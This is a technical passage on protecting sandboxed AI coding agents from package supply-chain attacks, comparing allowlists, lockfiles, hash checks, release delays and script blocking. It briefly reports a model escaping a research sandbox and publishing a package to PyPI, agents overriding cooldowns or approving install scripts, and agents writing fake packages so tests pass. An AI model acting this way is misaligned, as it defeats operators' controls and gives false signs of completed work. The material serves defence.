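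A mirror behind such a barrier cannot update itself. Someone has to download new packages on another machine, inspect them and copy them across. A firewall that lets the mirror contact only PyPI needs less work, but it leaves a way out, because PyPI also accepts uploads. Claude Mythos 5 affected outside systems by publishing a package there.

### Packages built into the image

After the escape, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected research sandboxes. An operator could go further by installing every package when building the image and giving the sandbox no network connection. An install command for an invented package name would then always fail, and agents would have no mirror to attack.

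For many tasks this is the better choice. If the test is to fix a bug in a known project, the operator knows which packages the project needs and can put them all in the image. Every run then uses the same versions, which makes the scores easier to compare.

The operator still needs a trustworthy source of packages when building the image. This can be a curated repository or a snapshot, and agents never need access to it. Reviewing one build is also much easier than reviewing thousands of runs, although a mistake in the build affects every run.

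Preinstalled packages don't suit tasks in which installation is part of the work. An agent cannot practise setting up an unfamiliar project if somebody has already set it up. It also cannot practise upgrading a project from NumPy 1.26 to 2.0 this way, because a Python environment normally can't hold both versions at once. A test cannot measure whether agents check package names if they have nothing to install.

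In open-ended tasks, where an agent may build an application with any libraries, the operator cannot know in advance which ones it will choose. An image with a few hundred popular packages would cover many of these tasks, but it would also push agents towards those packages and hide how they behave when they need a rare one, which is when models invent the most names.

Some of these tasks don't need a mirror if the image contains package files that nobody has installed yet. With the options `--no-index` and `--find-links`, pip ignores all registries and installs from a local folder. The folder can hold several versions of each package, so an agent could upgrade NumPy or set up a project with real install commands and no network connection. This doesn't work for open-ended tasks, because somebody has to predict which packages the agent will try to install.

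## What do allowlists, lockfiles and hashes protect against?

Allowlists, lockfiles and hash checks each compare an installation with an earlier record. An allowlist covers the package's name, a lockfile its version, and a hash check the contents of the downloaded file. Only an allowlist reliably stops an agent from installing a package an attacker has registered under a hallucinated name. Lockfiles and hashes make later installations match the first one, even if that one was malicious.

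### Comparing names with a list

Before a package manager installs anything, an allowlist check compares each package's name with a file of approved names and blocks the installation if a name is missing. None of pip, uv, npm and pnpm (an alternative JavaScript package manager) has a simple setting for this. Operators usually enforce the list through a curated mirror or a program that inspects install commands before they run.

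An allowlist check that reads only the install command can get the package name wrong. npm lets users install one package under another's name, so `npm install react@npm:other-package` puts `other-package` where programs expect to find `react`. A check that only looks for `react` on the allowlist would let this command through. The check also has to refuse web addresses and local files, which pip and npm accept in place of names. Dependencies don't appear in the command, so *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* recommends checking every package that the package manager has selected for installation.

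A uv constraints file limits the versions of the packages it lists, but it doesn't work as an allowlist. According to Astral, which makes uv, the file applies only to packages that something else has already requested. If an agent asks for a package that the file doesn't mention, uv installs it without restriction.

An allowlist should contain only packages that exist. If an administrator approves a name before anyone has registered it, the allowlist will accept whatever a stranger publishes under that name. Private package names carry the same risk if the package manager can also reach the public registry. npm therefore advises companies to own their scope on the public registry even if they publish nothing there.

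### Recording every version

To create a lockfile, the package manager works out the full set of dependencies and records the exact version of each. The file can be long; when Willison (2026) locked two packages with pip, it had 519 lines. Later installations use the recorded versions instead of the newest ones. According to Astral's *Locking and syncing*, new releases alone do not make a uv lockfile outdated, so a poisoned release reaches the project only after someone requests an upgrade.

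A lockfile would also have stopped an attack that the security company SafeDep demonstrated in January 2026. In the attack, described in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), an attacker shares a Python script that names a dependency without a version. When reviewers read the script, the package is harmless or does not exist yet. The attacker then publishes a malicious version, and `uv run` installs it the next time somebody runs the script, even though the script has not changed. A lockfile would have kept the harmless version. If the package did not exist yet, uv could not have written the lockfile, and the error would have exposed the false name.

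A lockfile helps only if the package manager follows it, and that depends on the command.

| Package manager | May change or ignore the lockfile | Keeps to the lockfile |
|---|---|---|
| uv | `uv run`, `uv sync` | `uv sync --locked` |
| npm | `npm install` | `npm ci` |
| pnpm | `pnpm add` | `pnpm install --frozen-lockfile` |
| pip | `pip install` with a package name | `pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt` |

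If an agent adds a dependency to the project's settings and types `uv run`, uv by default adds the package to the lockfile, then downloads and installs it before running the command. With `--locked`, uv reports an error instead. `npm install` keeps the locked versions as long as they fit the ranges in the project's `package.json`. If an agent changes a range so that a locked version no longer fits, `npm install` picks a new version and updates the lockfile.

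### Comparing the file with its hash

A version number does not guarantee that the file behind it is still the same, so most lockfiles also record hashes. In pip's format, an entry looks like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
FooProject == 1.2 \
    --hash=sha256:2cf24dba5fb0... \
    --hash=sha256:486ea46224d1...
```

The entry has two hashes because one version of a package can come as several files, such as a wheel and a source distribution. pip downloads one of the files, computes its SHA-256 hash and compares it with both hashes in the entry. It continues the installation if either matches, and otherwise stops with an error before it unpacks the file or runs any of its code.

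Even a tiny change to a file produces a completely different hash. The first hash in this example, from pip's documentation, is that of the word "hello". Capitalizing the H changes the hash to one beginning with 185f8db32271. Nobody knows a practical way to alter a file and keep its SHA-256 hash, so an attacker who replaces the file on a mirror cannot disguise the change.

The recorded hash protects against tampering only if it comes from somewhere other than the server that supplies the file. PyPI sends a hash with every download link, and pip uses it to detect damaged downloads. But an attacker who could replace the file on the server could also replace that hash, so pip does not treat it as protection against tampering.

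If one package in a pip requirements file has a hash, pip requires hashes for all of them. It also requires an exact version of each package and refuses any dependency that the file doesn't list. The file therefore works as an allowlist for that command, but it has no effect if the agent then runs a plain `pip install` with a new name. Pip 26.2 added a `--no-require-hashes` option, which limits the check to packages with a recorded hash.

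### How a lockfile preserves a bad choice

Suppose an agent needs Hugging Face's command-line tool and runs `uv add huggingface-cli`, but the package of that name belongs to an attacker. uv finds it on PyPI, picks the newest version, records that version and its hash in the lockfile, and installs it. The agent then commits the lockfile to the project's shared history. When a colleague runs `uv sync --locked`, uv downloads the same file and confirms that its hash matches the lockfile. All the checks pass, and every machine that builds the project gets the attacker's code.

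The hash is correct because uv computed it from the malicious file. It proves that the file hasn't changed since then, but not that it was safe. The same mistake is easy to make with pip. If a hash is missing, `--require-hashes` produces an error that shows the hash of the file pip fetched, which the documentation calls a convenient way to start a list of hashes. An agent trying to fix the error would probably copy that hash into the requirements file.

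Someone who publishes a project with a malicious registry in its settings can also include a lockfile with correct hashes for the malicious packages.

A lockfile is still useful after a bad installation, because it records exactly what the project installed. Once researchers identify a malicious package, a company can search its lockfiles for the name and version and find the affected projects. Without lockfiles, the company may have to use logs to work out what each project installed.

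### Who approves a new entry

Someone other than the agent has to approve new package names, or the agent could approve its own mistakes. The agent can propose changes to the allowlist or lockfile, but it should not be able to apply them. This means keeping the authoritative list outside the sandbox and giving the agent at most a copy. SSW's *Defend against package supply chain attacks* recommends treating lists of approved install scripts like code, with a person reviewing every change, and the same procedure suits package names.

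Automatically checking that the lockfile is consistent can't replace this review, because `npm ci` and `uv sync --locked` both accept a malicious package if the agent has added it properly to the project's settings and the lockfile.

A second model can sort the requests, but its agreement is weak evidence that a name is right. The models in Churilov's test invented many of the same names, which is why Schipper warns against relying on one model to check another. A reviewer has better evidence in the documentation of the project the agent is trying to use, reached through the project's official website, because it normally gives the correct package name.

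The review workload could be considerable. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that the security company Bloom measured two to three direct package installations a day on each developer's machine. For 50 developers, that would be 100 to 150 a day. Most of these packages have probably been approved already, but the article does not report how many names were new. Reviewers can save time by concentrating on names that a project has never used and leaving routine version updates to a release-age delay and a malware scan.

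### Why a list of websites is weaker

Many sandboxes allowlist websites rather than packages. An operator might block all connections except those to PyPI and its file server. This stops an agent from installing from an unknown registry, which most agents in the setup tests would otherwise have done. But it permits every package on PyPI, including any that an attacker registers later.

A firewall that checks web addresses when the agent connects also can't distinguish good packages from bad ones, because both can come from PyPI. If the list of allowed websites includes GitHub, the agent can also install code from any public project there, because pip accepts GitHub addresses. npm 12 refuses them by default, but an agent can override this in the command. A list of allowed websites therefore works best as a second barrier alongside a list of allowed packages, in case the agent tries to bypass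 the mirror.

### Waiting before installing

A release-age delay makes the package manager ignore any version younger than a set age, so that others have time to discover malware. Developers often call this a cooldown. The table shows how to set a seven-day delay.

| Package manager | Setting for seven days | Default |
|---|---|---|
| pip | `--uploaded-prior-to P7D` | No delay |
| uv | `--exclude-newer "7 days"` | No delay |
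| npm | `min-release-age=7` | No delay |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge: 10080` (in minutes) | One day |

The delay works well against takeovers of popular packages, which people usually notice quickly. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, reports that the security researcher William Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week. Registries remove most malware within hours, according to *pip v26.1 adds support for “Relative Dependency Cooldowns”*. Even a one-day delay would have blocked the package that Claude Mythos 5 published, which was public for less than an hour. It would also have blocked the malicious litellm releases, which *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* says people downloaded over 119,000 times in under three hours.

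Delaying the installation of new packages does much less against slopsquatting, because the attacker can wait out the delay. There is also no maintainer of a genuine package under the invented name who might notice the attack. If the malicious package stays up for 90 days and agents request it at a steady rate, a seven-day delay blocks about 8 percent of the requests. The delay helps more if scanners find the package in its first week.

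In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that delays work only because other people install new versions first and get hacked. This is partly true, since some attacks are discovered through their victims. But security companies' scanners, such as those that installed the Mythos 5 package, inspect new packages whether or not anyone has used them. If everyone adopted a delay, those scanners would still work, but malware that activates only on a real developer's machine might go undetected until the delay had passed.

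### When a delay holds back a security fix

A delay on installing new releases holds back urgent repairs as well as malicious releases. If researchers publish a serious flaw in a package on the same day as the version that fixes it, a project with a seven-day delay keeps the flawed version for a week while attackers already know how to exploit it. In this situation, npm's command for repairing known flaws, `npm audit fix`, keeps the flawed version, warns the user and reports failure.

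Developers can exempt a package from the delay, but in npm the exemption covers every future version, so an attacker who later takes over the package faces no delay. pnpm also lets developers exempt a single version. In an example published by pnpm (2025), an engineer at the Seattle Times does this for critical fixes. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, automatically skips its own delay for security updates.

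Dependabot's delay applies only to the updates it proposes, not to install commands that an agent runs. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had adopted a delay by the end of April 2026. Most of those that kept a general delay chose seven days. Another project had written `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`, so the setting had no effect. Dependabot has since made a three-day delay the default.

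### Ways around the delay

An agent can switch a delay off. In npm, a command-line option overrides the project's settings, and uv accepts `--exclude-newer false`. Agents that work hard to get past errors may well find these options. Operators can avoid the problem by enforcing the delay on a server that the agent cannot change. For example, gem.coop, a community registry for Ruby, is testing an address that holds back new packages for 48 hours.

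uv's error messages can also confuse an agent. To make results repeatable, uv treats versions inside the delay as if they did not exist and does not mention the delay in the error. An agent that asks for a genuine but very new package may conclude that it has the wrong name and guess another.

A lockfile can let a new package bypass a delay on new releases if the machine that wrote the lockfile had no such delay. Bundler, Ruby's package manager, does not apply its delay to versions already in the lockfile. pnpm rechecks locked packages by default, but ishu-dev's *pnpm 11.3 Adds trustLockfile* describes a setting that skips the recheck to save time. The setting is reasonable if the lockfile has already passed the same checks elsewhere, but not if an agent has just written it.

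### Blocking install scripts

npm 12 and pnpm skip install scripts unless the project has approved them. pnpm adopted this default in January 2025, eighteen months before npm, according to dates that the blogger Robert took from the npm registry. It blocks the most common method of recent attacks. Socket reports that almost every worm and password stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation.

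When nobody has reviewed a script, npm only prints a warning unless the user has turned on `strict-allow-scripts`, while pnpm reports an error by default. An error is harder for an agent to overlook, but the agent may respond by approving the script. npm stores approvals in `package.json`, which coding agents routinely edit, so reviewers need to watch for changes there.

Blocking install scripts usually delays malicious code by only a few minutes, because a coding agent soon imports the new package to test its own code. Blocking does help against packages deep in the dependency chain that the program never loads. If an attacker takes over a package whose script is already approved, an update can still bring in a hostile script.

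The block also doesn't cover commands in the project's own files. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes the Miasma worm, which affected 121 code repositories. The worm added the same short command to seven kinds of settings file, including those of npm, Claude Code and the editor VS Code. The command started a program that stole passwords. Depending on the file, it ran when somebody installed the dependencies, ran the tests or opened the folder. No malicious dependency was involved, so allowlists and lockfiles would not have helped either.

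pip's `--only-binary :all:` option, the nearest equivalent for Python, likewise does not stop code that runs on import or through a `.pth` file.

### Scanning for malware and checking the publisher

uv can compare the packages in a lockfile with OSV's list of known malware before installing them. If it finds a match, it stops. This feature is still experimental, and users have to turn it on by setting `UV_MALWARE_CHECK=1`. It cannot detect a package that nobody has reported, so it gives little protection in the first hours of an attack. Scanners that examine the package itself can find new malware, but they can also miss hidden code or raise false alarms.

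Vulnerability scanners are not a substitute for these measures. `npm audit` mainly finds accidental mistakes in honest packages, and a new malicious package usually has no entry in the databases it searches. A scanner can also fail silently. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* warns that its lockfile may have two parts, and that a scanner that reads only the first will report that the project has no dependencies and therefore no problems.

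pnpm can also check how a version reached the registry. Some projects publish through an automated process that leaves evidence of where the package came from. With the setting `trustPolicy: no-downgrade`, pnpm refuses a new version if the evidence is weaker than for earlier ones, which can reveal an attacker who has stolen a password and published by hand. It would probably not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the attackers used the project's own release process. In another case, Bloom found that npm identified trusted projects by their GitHub address rather than by a permanent number. Adebayo reports that this left more than 1,500 packages open to takeover without stolen credentials until GitHub fixed the flaw in October 2026.

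### Which defence stops which attack

The table assumes that the allowlist contains only names, and that the agent can add packages to the lockfile but not to the allowlist. The lockfile column covers only versions, because hashes have their own column. The delay is seven days, and the malware scan uses a list of known malicious packages.

| Attack | Allowlist | Lockfile | Hash check | Delay | Install scripts off | Malware scan |
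|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name, unregistered | Stops it | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Invented name, registered by an attacker | Stops it | No | No | First seven days | Until import | If already reported |
| Lookalike name | Stops it | No | No | First seven days | Until import | If already reported |
| Taken-over release | No | Until an update | Until an update | Usually | Until import | If already reported |
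| Hostile registry | No | Sometimes | If already locked | No | Until import | Rarely |
| Altered file | No | No | If already locked | Sometimes | Until import | Rarely |

An unregistered name fails to install with or without any of these checks.

Once an attacker registers an invented or lookalike name, the agent can add the attacker's package to the lockfile like any other, and the package manager records a hash that matches it. The allowlist blocks both kinds of name, but a tired reviewer is more likely to approve a lookalike by mistake than an invented name. The delay on new packages doesn't stop the many lookalikes that have been on the registries for years.

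If an attacker takes over an approved package, the allowlist still admits the malicious release because its name is approved. The lockfile and hashes keep the project on the older, clean version until somebody updates. The new lockfile then contains the malicious version and its correct hash. This delay usually gives others enough time to find the problem before the project updates.

A hostile registry can get past an allowlist by offering a package under an approved name. A lockfile helps if the attacker relies on a higher version number, as in dependency confusion, because the package manager requests only the locked version. It does not help if the registry puts altered code under that same version number. A hash check catches the altered code if the project already recorded the hash from a trustworthy source, but not if the agent is adding the package for the first time. A waiting period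 after publication fails because the registry supplies the publication dates and can falsify them. Scanning against a public malware list rarely helps, since the list is unlikely to cover a package that exists only on the hostile registry.

An altered file has the right name and version, so only a hash check can detect it. A delay on installing new files helps only if the altered file has a recent date. uv checks each file's upload time, so with a delay set it would ignore a file that an attacker had just added to an old release. If the attacker changes a file on a company's mirror, the recorded date may stay the same.

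An allowlist and a lockfile with hashes together protect against every risk in the table except the taken-over release, as long as a reviewer controls both. The delay protects against most of what remains. Scanning and blocking scripts take little effort to add, but neither can replace the allowlist, the lockfile with hashes or the delay.

### One agent, one missing package

Suppose a company asks an agent to collect figures from tables in 200 PDF files. The allowlist includes `pandas`, a library for working with tables, but nothing that can read tables from a PDF. The agent needs `tabula-py` but proposes `tabula`, an unrelated package that formats text tables.

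`tabula` would pass every check except the allowlist. The package dates from 2012, so the delay would not block it. Nobody has reported it as malware, and uv would lock it with a correct hash. Installing it would do little harm, because the agent would soon find that the package cannot read PDFs. But if an attacker had registered the name years ago and escaped detection, the agent would run the attacker's code when it first imported the package.

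With the allowlist, the installation fails, and the agent sends a request with the name, the purpose and where it found the name. The reviewer reads the description on PyPI, sees that the package does something else, and finds `tabula-py` in the PDF tool's documentation. The reviewer then locks `tabula-py` and its dependencies on a machine outside the sandbox, with a seven-day delay, and approves any new names. The agent installs from that lockfile with hash checking on.

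The same files protect later runs. If an attacker takes over `tabula-py` next month, the agent will still install the locked version. If the agent follows a project's instructions to use a stranger's registry, pip will reject any copy of the package whose hash differs. When the reviewer updates the lockfile, the delay excludes versions released in the previous week.

While the request is pending, the agent should be able to work on other parts of the task or end the run with a clear report. If its instructions allow neither, it may write a fake `tabula-py` to make the tests pass, as the agents in Matter's study did with packages they could not get. If the proposed name does not exist on PyPI, the reviewer should refuse it rather than add it to the list for later. For a small job, the reviewer can also tell the agent to write the missing function itself, which avoids adding a dependency.
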